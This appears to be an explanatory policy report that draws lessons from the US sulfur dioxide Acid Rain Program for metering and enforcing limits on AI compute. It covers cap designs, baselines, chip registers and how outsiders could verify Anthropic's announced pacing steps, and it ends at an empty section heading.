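# Compute Metering and Enforceable AI Limits: Lessons from Sulfur Dioxide Monitoring

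## The sulfur dioxide program and the idea of limiting AI compute

The United States has limited sulfur dioxide from power plants since 1995 under its Acid Rain Program. Congress capped total emissions, divided the cap into permits that firms could trade, and required plants to measure their smokestack emissions continuously. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and during 2026 researchers, executives and politicians argued over whether to limit it. Such a limit would need a compute meter, meaning records, sensors or chip features that show how much compute a company used and for what. The sulfur program gives some idea of the parts a compute meter would need, because the government built a measuring system for a whole industry.

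### Acid rain and the 1990 law

In the United States, sulfur dioxide comes mainly from coal-burning power plants. In the air, it reacts along with nitrogen oxides to form acids that reach the ground in rain and snow or as dry particles. By the late 1980s, many people were concerned that these acids were damaging forests, lakes and buildings in the northeastern states and southeastern Canada. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, trace part of the problem to earlier regulation. To meet local air-quality standards in the 1970s, utilities had built more than 400 tall stacks, many over 500 feet high, which cleared the air nearby but sent the gas tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

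Before 1990, regulators had mostly set one emission rate for a whole class of plants or told owners which equipment to install, regardless of the cost at a particular site. Congress took a different approach in Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments, which President George H. W. Bush signed that year. Title IV aimed to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions to ten million tons below the 1980 national total of about 25.9 million.

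*The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) describes the program's method, cap-and-trade. The government limits the total tons that can be emitted in a period, creates one allowance for each ton, and sells the allowances or gives them away. Under Title IV, plants got them free, by formula. At the end of the period, each owner surrenders one allowance for every ton the plant emitted. An owner who is short can buy allowances, burn cleaner coal, install a scrubber that removes the gas from the flue, or run the plant less. An owner with allowances left over can sell them or save them for a later year.

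A made-up example shows why economists like allowance trading. Suppose plants A and B each emit 10,000 tons and hold 7,000 allowances, and that cutting a ton costs A $100 and B $400. Under a uniform rule, each plant cuts 3,000 tons, at a combined cost of $1.5 million. If they can trade, A cuts 6,000 tons for $600,000 and sells B 3,000 allowances at, say, $250 each. B pays $750,000 instead of $1.2 million, A makes $150,000 after paying for its cuts, and total emissions are still 14,000 tons.

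The program depended on measuring each plant's emissions accurately. A plant that under-reported by 1,000 tons would in effect have given itself 1,000 free allowances, making every honest seller's allowances worth a little less. Congress set an automatic fine of $2,000 for each ton emitted without an allowance, far more than it expected compliance to cost.

The program had two phases. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly the entire fossil-fuel fleet of the continental United States, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half of what the power sector emitted in 1980.

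Power-sector emissions fell 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, while coal-fired generation rose 25 percent. The 2004 figure is above the cap because owners had cut emissions early and banked the unused allowances. Emissions reached 8.95 million tons in 2007, and Schmalensee and Stavins put compliance at nearly 100 percent. The program also cost far less than forecast. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency expected implementation to cost $6.1 billion; in 1998 an electricity industry institute and an independent think tank estimated $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion. Not all of the savings came from trading. Railroad deregulation had made it cheap to ship low-sulfur coal east from Wyoming and Montana, and about half of the original 263 units complied by switching or blending fuels.

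Schmalensee and Stavins put the program's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of the gain is in human health, which was not the benefit Congress had in mind, because sulfur dioxide also turns into fine particles that people breathe in. Lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than expected. Court decisions and the regulations that followed them had nearly destroyed the market by 2012.

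The health result matters to anyone thinking of copying the program. Congress was largely wrong about which harm it was preventing, but the program worked anyway because the sulfur dioxide it counted in tons contributed to both acid rain and illness.

### Compute, and why people want to limit it

Training builds or improves an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the model along the way. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist of huge numbers of simple arithmetic steps on specialized chips, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

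Bornstein and Bedi (2026) report in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the largest training runs were approaching 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026. A short exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. They estimate that at 2.5 billion prompts a day, OpenAI uses something like 10^27 FLOP a year just answering its users, about as much as one of those training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit), some 17 times its capacity two years earlier.

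The case for regulating AI through compute comes mostly from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. Large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity, which makes them detectable. A supplier can refuse to sell or rent them, and people can measure and report how much computation they do. Their production also depends on very few firms. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by scientific advisers to the United Nations, gives much the same reasons.

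The comparison with sulfur weakens, however, because compute is not itself a harm. A ton of sulfur dioxide does damage wherever it comes down, but a trillion trillion FLOP might go into a weather model, a homework helper or a system that can break into banks. Sastry and colleagues write that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and that some specialized models have dangerous uses at small scale. Unlike a ton of sulfur dioxide, a given amount of compute can also do more over time, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability. A FLOP ceiling set this year will therefore allow more capable systems next year.

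Two proposals from early 2026 borrow directly from emissions markets, but they treat the gap between compute and harm quite differently. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February, concedes that "Compute is not harm." Christoph would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, sell tradable permits for it, and multiply each developer's permit requirement by a risk factor that independent evaluators set. A company with strong safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute than a careless one. The hard part would then be evaluation rather than metering, because evaluators would have to turn a judgment about safety into a multiplier worth a great deal of money. Christoph also notes that developers could evade the cap by splitting a large job into pieces that each fall below the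 threshold.

Bornstein and Bedi instead want to lower energy use and give universities and small firms a better chance. They would limit only inference, because they think a cap on all development would hurt research. In their model, a company uses x FLOP at a cost of a each, and its model's error falls as 1/x^k. The company's best choice is then x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If a FLOP also has a market price b, the best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). The result is sound but modest, since any price on FLOP would reduce use. Their formula for allocating allowances is a bigger problem. It multiplies a company's own FLOP use by an efficiency benchmark, so the total supply grows with the industry unless the regulator keeps tightening the benchmark. This makes the scheme closer to an efficiency standard than to the fixed tonnage of Title IV.

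### The kinds of compute limit

Most proposals for a compute limit don't involve a market. The simplest kind caps the FLOP used in a single training run. A company may not train a model above the cap, or may do so only with a license. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four include a specific figure. The four, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button"; Scher and colleagues' draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability; Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

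| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | License or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The proposed prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. Compared with the largest runs at the start of 2026, the two loosest would have stopped almost nothing at first, while the strictest would have banned runs a thousandth of that size. Scher and colleagues would also monitor any cluster of 16 or more H100s, including those at many universities and ordinary businesses. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would also limit a cluster's speed, in FLOP per second, so that nobody could assemble the hardware for a prohibited run and finish it before an inspector arrived. People also argued about how large the cut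 in the sulfur program should be, but the options were nowhere near a thousandfold apart.

A ceiling on one run also misses most of the compute that goes into building better models. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to uses such as experiments, trial runs and data generation. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a regulator delays training runs but not experiments, companies accumulate better algorithms in the meantime, and progress jumps when the next run is approved.

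Some proposals would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested that companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Two of the group's members, Larsen and Dean, later proposed a direct cap on capabilities research in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on this research. They estimate that a 15 percent ceiling from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They call the estimate rough, and it depends on how much compute limits research,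 which is not publicly known according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

A share limit also requires somebody to decide what each job was for, a difficulty the sulfur program never faced. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), enforcement depends on a meaningful line between inference, safety research and capability research, but current labels are limited. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, for example, came from best-effort labels covering one week. To get around this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety work, so that a firm that labeled capability research as safety work would be giving it to its competitors.

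The most ambitious proposals are treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft would move AI chips into monitored facilities with on-site inspectors and require operators to switch off hardware whose use nobody could verify. Lifland thinks some treaty like this is probably necessary, because making advanced AI safe will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable and instead backs legislation with speed limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The politics are not promising for either approach. After Amodei first called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). The accord that six American companies signed at the White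 House later that month consists of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

### What must be measurable, and by when

A limit can be enforced only if someone can show that it was broken, and the evidence needed depends on the limit. For a ceiling on one training run, an inspector needs the run's FLOP count and some way to tell whether ten smaller jobs were really one large one. For a share limit, the inspector needs the company's total compute as well as its parts, since a company that hid a tenth of its chips could report a false percentage. For a treaty, each side needs a fair idea of every large stock of chips in the other's territory, including undeclared ones. Measuring the amount of compute is not enough for any of these limits. On Bornstein and Bedi's figures, OpenAI's users account for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of inference every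 day, twice the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. A meter that recorded only the amount could not distinguish a day of ordinary chatbot traffic from a banned training run.

Researchers disagree, even within one organization, about whether a meter must exist before a limit does. Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs verified compute disclosure, in which a company regularly reports how it used its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. Without this, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Yet three months earlier, the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, had written that the government could order companies to slow down right away with essentially no further preparation, and that preparing would mainly make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. Both views can be right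 if the early limit is crude enough, since an order to use all compute to serve customers is much easier to police than a 15 percent ceiling. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries more about the consequences of not preparing, and expects that policymakers would then rush to adopt a flawed mechanism.

The time available is short by the standards of the sulfur program. Congress left more than four years between the 1990 law and the first year plants had to hold allowances. Larsen and Dean published their proposal in mid-November 2026, about six weeks before they would like the ceiling to start. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a meter designed for today's data centers would soon have to cover several times as much hardware.

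## Whether the monitors came before the limit

Congress ordered the sulfur dioxide monitors and the cap in the same law. Plants had working monitors before they had to hold allowances, but utilities installed them already knowing roughly how many tons they could emit. The program is therefore a weaker precedent for measuring first and limiting later than it appears. Governments have tried other sequences, with carbon dioxide in the United States and Europe and with particulates in Surat, India. Those cases help to separate the measurements a government needs to agree on a limit from the ones it needs only to enforce it.

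### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 15, 1990 | Title IV becomes law, with the cap, the allowance formulas and the order to install monitors |
| May 15, 1992 | Deadline for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue monitoring rules |
| January 1993 | EPA issues the rules |
| November 15, 1993 | Deadline for monitors at first-phase units |
| January 1, 1995 | Cap begins for first-phase units; deadline for monitors at all other units |
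| January 1, 2000 | Cap begins for the other units |

Section 412 of the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, 2011) set the monitoring deadlines. Congress gave EPA 18 months to write rules for continuous emission monitors, which measure the concentration and flow of gas in a smokestack around the clock. EPA took about 26 months to issue its rule, Part 75, which covers how power plants must monitor, check and report their emissions. The delay left the owners of first-phase units ten months to install their equipment, while litigation over the rule continued.

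First-phase units then had about 13 months of measurement before their first capped year. The others had five years, since Congress wanted monitors on them by 1995 but did not cap them until 2000. They probably needed some of that time. Three EPA officials, Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, write in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* that the program's data were not very good at first and that making them very good took several years of work with the utilities.

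Congress also made it risky for an owner to install monitors late. If a unit had no valid data, and its owner could not establish its emissions to EPA's satisfaction in some other way, the agency had to treat the unit as running without any pollution controls. The owner was then liable for any excess emissions calculated on that basis, so a missing monitor did not postpone the limit.

Congress divided up the cap using formulas in the law, as Chan and colleagues describe, and the monitors played no part. The basic first-phase formula took the heat content of the fuel that a unit burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987, which utilities had already reported to the federal government, and multiplied it by 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu). A unit that burned 20 trillion Btu of coal a year would get 50 million pounds' worth, or 25,000 allowances.

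Old fuel records were a good basis for allocating allowances because, by 1990, owners could no longer change how much coal they had burned in 1986 to get a bigger share. The formula also applied the same emission rate to every unit, so a plant did not get extra allowances for having been dirtier. Congress therefore did not have to know how much sulfur dioxide each plant had emitted. It needed the monitors only to check, from 1995, whether each owner held enough allowances.

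### Carbon dioxide: monitors without a cap

The 1990 law contains a natural test of whether measurement leads to a limit. In section 821, Congress ordered the same power plants to monitor and report their carbon dioxide but set no limit on it. EPA wrote the requirement into Part 75 alongside the sulfur rules. Plants could have estimated their carbon dioxide from fuel samples, but Schakenbach and colleagues report that every coal-fired unit in the program measured it in the stack. This was probably because the units already had flow monitors for sulfur dioxide, so measuring a second gas cost little extra.

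Ten northeastern states relied on Part 75 for monitoring when they began capping carbon dioxide from their power plants in 2009, under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. EPA also used Part 75 measurements for its national greenhouse gas reporting program.

A federal cap did not follow. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill for greenhouse gases in 2009, but it failed to win enough support in the Senate, and by 2010 both Congress and the White House had given up on it. By then the largest coal plants had been measuring their carbon dioxide for about 15 years. Chan and colleagues do not list poor measurement among the causes of the defeat, which they attribute to skepticism about climate change, worries about cost and the role of government, and the lack of commitments from large emerging economies such as China and India.

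Nitrogen oxides from the same smokestacks had a different history. In October 1998 EPA added rules to Part 75 for measuring the total mass of nitrogen oxides a plant emitted, because it expected states or the federal government to want a limit soon. They did, and the trading program that took effect in 2003 adopted those rules unchanged. Preparing the measurement in advance seems to have been worthwhile in both cases, but only a limit on nitrogen oxides had enough political support. This suggests that people who want compute meters as a route to an AI limit shouldn't expect the meters to create support for one. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That resembles the objection about China and India in 2009, and better records of American data centers would not resolve it.

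### The European carbon market: a cap without a baseline

The European Union had the opposite problem when it started its carbon market in 2005. It had a limit and required companies to report verified emissions from the first year, but it had no reliable record of their earlier emissions. Each member state set its own cap. The European Commission says that states based these first caps on estimates and issued more allowances than companies needed.

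Traders learned of the surplus in the spring of 2006, when several countries published their emissions for 2005. IEMA (2006), a British professional body for environmental managers, reported that the price of an allowance fell from €30 on April 24 to €11.50 on May 2, then recovered to around €14 later in the month. The full data came out on May 15, and Ellerman and Buchner, in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that emissions in 2005 were about 4 percent below the number of allowances. For the whole first phase, from 2005 to 2007, Britain's National Audit Office (2012) put the combined cap at 6,542 million tons of carbon dioxide and verified emissions at 6,093 million, a gap of about 7 percent. Only Italy, Spain, Slovenia and the United Kingdom emitted more than their allocations. Companies could not save first-phase allowances for later years, so by the end of 2007 the allowances were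 worth almost nothing.

The lack of a baseline also made it hard to judge whether the policy had worked. A surplus of allowances could mean that governments had handed out too many, or that companies had cut emissions in response to the price. Ellerman and Buchner had to estimate how much each contributed, because no verified emissions figures existed for the years before the market.

The EU still kept the market. The Commission describes the first phase as a pilot for "learning by doing", and it used the experience to cut national allocations for the second phase. Companies had a reason to build proper monitoring because they had to surrender allowances for what they emitted. In effect, the EU spent three years measuring emissions under a weak cap and used the results as its baseline.

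Estimates caused much trouble in Europe and little in the United States, partly because the American cut was much larger. The American cap for 2000 was about half of the power sector's 1980 emissions of 17.5 million tons. If the 1980 figure had been 7 percent too high, the cap would still have required a cut of about 45 percent. The first European caps were close to what companies were going to emit anyway, so a 7 percent error was enough to remove the limit.

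For compute too, a cap slightly below a company's current use would need a much more accurate baseline than a cap far below it. Some limits need no record of past use, such as a ceiling on the FLOP in one training run or on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Christoph's tradable permits would need a baseline, since somebody would have to choose the total amount of compute to allow.

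Congress's method of using old records would work badly in that case. If a company's compute triples every year, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's spending on compute has grown, a three-year-old baseline is about 27 times too small. A more recent baseline would reward whichever company had rushed to get the most chips.

### Surat: monitors for everybody, a cap for half

The best evidence on what a cap adds to monitoring comes from Surat, an industrial city in the state of Gujarat. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a randomized trial of a market in particulate matter, the fine soot and dust from industrial boilers (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*). About 85 percent of the plants in the trial were textile plants. Existing rules limited the concentration of particulates in each plant's smoke, and about three in ten plants exceeded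 the limit in a survey before the trial.

Of the 318 plants in the final sample, 162 went into the market and 156 stayed under the old rules as a control group. Plants in both groups had continuous monitors, and the researchers began collecting readings in April 2019. The regulator then ran two mock trading periods, in which plants traded for vouchers instead of real money. The real market opened in mid-September with a total cap of 280,000 kilograms per 30 days. By January 2020 the regulator had cut the cap by 39 percent to 170,000, and it kept it there. The market ran for ten compliance periods until March 2021, with a break of almost seven months because of COVID-19 and a shorter one around Diwali.

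Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than control plants. They held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 percent of the time, and Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading lowered the cost of a given amount of pollution control by 11 percent. Since the control plants also had monitors, the difference comes from the cap and the trading, which suggests that plants with monitors but no new limit emit considerably more than they would under one. Because the trial had no plants without monitors, it cannot show whether monitoring had an effect of its own.

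Greenstone and colleagues note that few readings came in between April and July 2019, when plants had monitors but the market had not begun. The regulator postponed the start by two weeks, partly to get more plants reporting. Over the whole trial, 20 of the 156 control plants never reported any data, compared with 6 of the 162 plants in the market. Seven control plants closed for part of the trial, so closures can't explain the whole gap. Even with the market running, 73 percent of the monthly records for individual smokestacks had some hours missing.

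People rarely maintain a meter well when nothing depends on its readings. This weakens the case for having AI companies report their compute for a year or two before anybody discusses a limit. Surat's mock periods are a possible compromise. A regulator could announce a provisional ceiling and have companies report against it for a few months, so that everybody could find out which records were missing before penalties began.

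### The case for building compute meters now

Lifland made the fullest case for starting with measurement in a November 2026 post, arguing that even rules that never mention compute need verified compute disclosure. A company could cheat by using hidden machines or by misleading the auditor about what its visible machines were doing.

Lifland applies this to a rule that makes a company wait before it uses a new model for its own research. Such a rule needs almost the same records as a rule about quantities. An auditor has to confirm that no internal job is running the restricted model, and has to separate internal jobs from customers' jobs, because the company could release the model to the public and then use it for research through the public service. The company could also do research with a competitor's model. These checks are useless if some of the company's chips are missing from the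 records.

Rules that only require safeguards have a similar problem. If the penalty for lacking a safeguard is a halt to large training runs, someone has to be able to tell whether the company has stopped. A company could also switch a safeguard off on hidden machines.

Lifland rates the confidence behind the post as medium, and its detailed claims are a little weaker than its headline, with disclosure described as "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" for several kinds of rule. A rule also needs more verification the more companies want to break it. Whistleblowers and mutual suspicion might be enough to enforce a modest waiting period that every large company wanted, but they would not be enough to enforce a ceiling that made a company lose its lead.

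Many others besides the AI Futures Project want some kind of meter. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that a coordinated pause would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of the critics in that article, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all, and neither side can prove much without a way to check.

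The sulfur timeline adds a practical reason to start early. EPA had a clear instruction from Congress, a known list of pollutants and equipment that already existed, and it still needed more than two years to write the rule. Congress could accept this delay because acid rain did its damage slowly. A government that decides to limit AI after an accident or a sudden jump in capabilities may want the limit within weeks.

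### What outsiders could check about Anthropic's pacing steps

Anthropic's announcements of November 30, 2026 are a good test of Lifland's argument because they are real commitments with no agreed way of checking them. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. It has also paused model launches and let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to alignment (making AI systems behave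 as their developers intend) and related projects.

Anyone can check a pause in launches, since customers would notice a new model on sale, but the pretraining delay is much harder to verify. Responding to StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how anyone could rule out that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose a lie.

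Full compute records would answer only part of that reader's question. An auditor could use them to confirm that no large pretraining run started before January, but would need dated internal documents to show that Anthropic had planned to start one in November and so had delayed it. In future, companies could provide this evidence by filing their training schedules with a regulator in advance, much as Congress tied the fuel baseline to years that nobody could change.

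The 14-day wait would need the kind of records Lifland describes, showing which model did the work in every internal job. It would also need a definition of when training ends. Developers save and test intermediate versions of a model during training, and a company could do useful research with a nearly finished version before the 14 days began. Amodei proposes a similar legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would make using an intermediate version much more tempting.

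A compute meter could show whether the share of compute going to alignment rose when the staff moved. That would be more informative than the moves themselves, which would appear in personnel records but not on the meter.

The evaluators inside Anthropic are the closest thing to an existing check. Amodei's proposed legislation would have them judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. If their access includes the systems that schedule jobs on the company's chips, they could confirm the delay and the waiting period now, without new technology. The public would then be trusting the evaluators' word instead of Amodei's, which is an improvement, but no one could yet compare Anthropic with its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made this point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns, calling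 for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Lifland also values the wait as practice. These estimates are uncertain, but they imply that the waiting period is the more important of the two steps, and it is also the harder one to check.

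### The case for starting with crude limits

Some limits require little metering. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), thinks that if countries agreed to halt training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check. It is much easier to tell whether a large data center is running than what it is computing. On this view, more precise monitoring tools would later allow the data centers to restart.

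Governments have also written compute thresholds into law without any independent meter. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites American export rules from 2025 that covered the weights (the learned numbers) of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The US government withdrew those rules within months, for reasons that had little to do with measurement. Thresholds like this rely on companies to calculate their own compute use. That is probably good enough when the penalty for crossing the threshold is extra paperwork, but much less so if the penalty is a ban.

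A simple definition can replace a precise meter too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that a regulator could count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Companies could not evade that rule by relabeling jobs, and experts would not argue about where to draw the line. But in Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, so a 15 percent ceiling on everything would leave most of its chips idle and still force it to turn some customers away. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because selling access to outsiders spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do.

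There is also a risk of building the wrong meter. In 1990 Congress told EPA to measure sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, the opacity of the smoke and the flow of gas. Designers of compute meters have no such list. A system that recorded the FLOP in each training run would do little to enforce a 15 percent ceiling on capabilities research, which also includes thousands of small experiments. A fortnightly report of percentages would not reveal that a company had trained one model above a treaty's threshold. If companies spend two years perfecting one of these systems and legislators then choose the other kind of limit, much of the work will be wasted, and the companies may cite their investment as an argument against the better rule.

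This objection is strongest against the parts of a meter that involve judgment, particularly the labels separating capabilities work from safety work. It is much weaker against a complete list of a company's chips and a basic log of which jobs ran on them and when. Nearly every limit under discussion would need both, including a shutdown, since an inspector has to know which buildings to visit. Companies and governments could start the list and the log now and leave the labels until someone writes the rule.

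## Listing every source that must be metered

A monitor measures only the smokestack it sits in, so a regulator has to know about every large source for the measurements to be of much use. Power plants were easy to list. A coal plant can't move, it needs trainloads of fuel and a connection to the grid, and utilities had been reporting their fuel use to the federal government for years. Congress named the first-phase plants in the 1990 law, with the number of allowances each would get. AI chips are much harder to list, because their owners can ship them abroad, resell them or rent them to someone in another country.

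### Which power plants needed monitors

The Acid Rain Program covers units that burn fossil fuels and serve a generator of more than 25 megawatts. In 2004 it covered 3,391 units, according to Schakenbach and colleagues. In 1993 EPA exempted new units of 25 megawatts or less, but only if they burned fuel with no more than 0.05 percent sulfur by weight. Without that condition, an owner could have escaped the cap by building many small coal units. By a rough calculation, a 25-megawatt unit running all year would emit about 1,800 tons of sulfur dioxide on coal with 1 percent sulfur, and about 55 tons on oil that just met the condition.

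Among the covered units, only those that burn coal must measure their sulfur dioxide in the stack. Oil and gas units can meter their fuel, test its sulfur content and calculate the emissions, although most of them still monitor nitrogen oxides in the stack. Since 1998, oil and gas units that emit no more than 25 tons of sulfur dioxide and 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year have had a simpler option. They can multiply the heat content of their fuel by a default emission rate, which EPA set deliberately high. Instead of tracking the fuel, the owner can report that the unit burned the maximum possible amount in every hour it ran. *Part 75 Monitoring Methodologies* (McKinney, Tafoya and Zintgraff, 2023) describes this method as likely to overestimate emissions.

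EPA chose the 25-ton limit because the units that could qualify produced less than 1 percent of the program's emissions. Schakenbach and colleagues explain that if the limit is too low, small plants pay for equipment that measures little of the total, and the agency has to check all their reports. If it is too high, they write, a significant share of the tons in the market will be overestimates, which is unfair to the owners who have to cover them with allowances. By 2023, only 15 percent of units had stack monitors for sulfur dioxide, but those monitors measured 96 percent of the gas.

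The small emitters in the program stayed on the list. They reported every year and surrendered allowances like everyone else, and differed only in using a cheaper method of measurement.

### Building a register of AI chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, and a hidden building may be hard to find. A register would probably combine four kinds of evidence.

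The first is production and sales. TSMC fabricates the chips and does most of their specialized packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory. A regulator could compare the number of chips that leave the packaging plants with the number that Nvidia and its competitors report selling. Chip makers already have to keep some of these counts. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company can get a license to sell certain AI chips to China only if its shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of its shipments to American customers.

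The buyers would supply the second kind of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. Owners of existing chips would declare them when an agreement began. Inspectors could then count the chips in each building and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Later generations of chips could also show roughly where they are by measuring how long their signals take to reach servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart warn that this depends on a secret key inside the chip, and that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

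Electricity records are a third check, because a data center draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size or larger worldwide, which is fewer than the generating units in the Acid Rain Program. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is 10,000 to 30,000. Loads that small look like those of millions of ordinary businesses. Cryptocurrency mines of any size are hard to tell from data centers by their load, since they also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 of them, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

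The fourth check is satellite images, which reveal large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers. Only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have any cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them is suspicious. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. One researcher's image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, but four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

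Outsiders can already trace part of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located the buildings that hold about 3 million of them, or 15 percent, though it was looking only for large sites. It could name the company that owns 15.7 million, or 78 percent. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

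An H100 does roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so a million chips that fast, fully used, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the largest at the start of 2026, in 12 days. Real training runs are perhaps a third as efficient, so it would take five weeks. The missing chips probably belong to many different owners, but a treaty partner would want stronger evidence of that.

The task gets easier once new chips go straight into a register. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then have to search only for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips would also matter less each year if the industry kept growing. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, so chips hidden at the start of such a period would soon be few compared with the registered ones. This advantage would shrink if better algorithms let the old chips do more.

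### Smuggled, resold and rented chips

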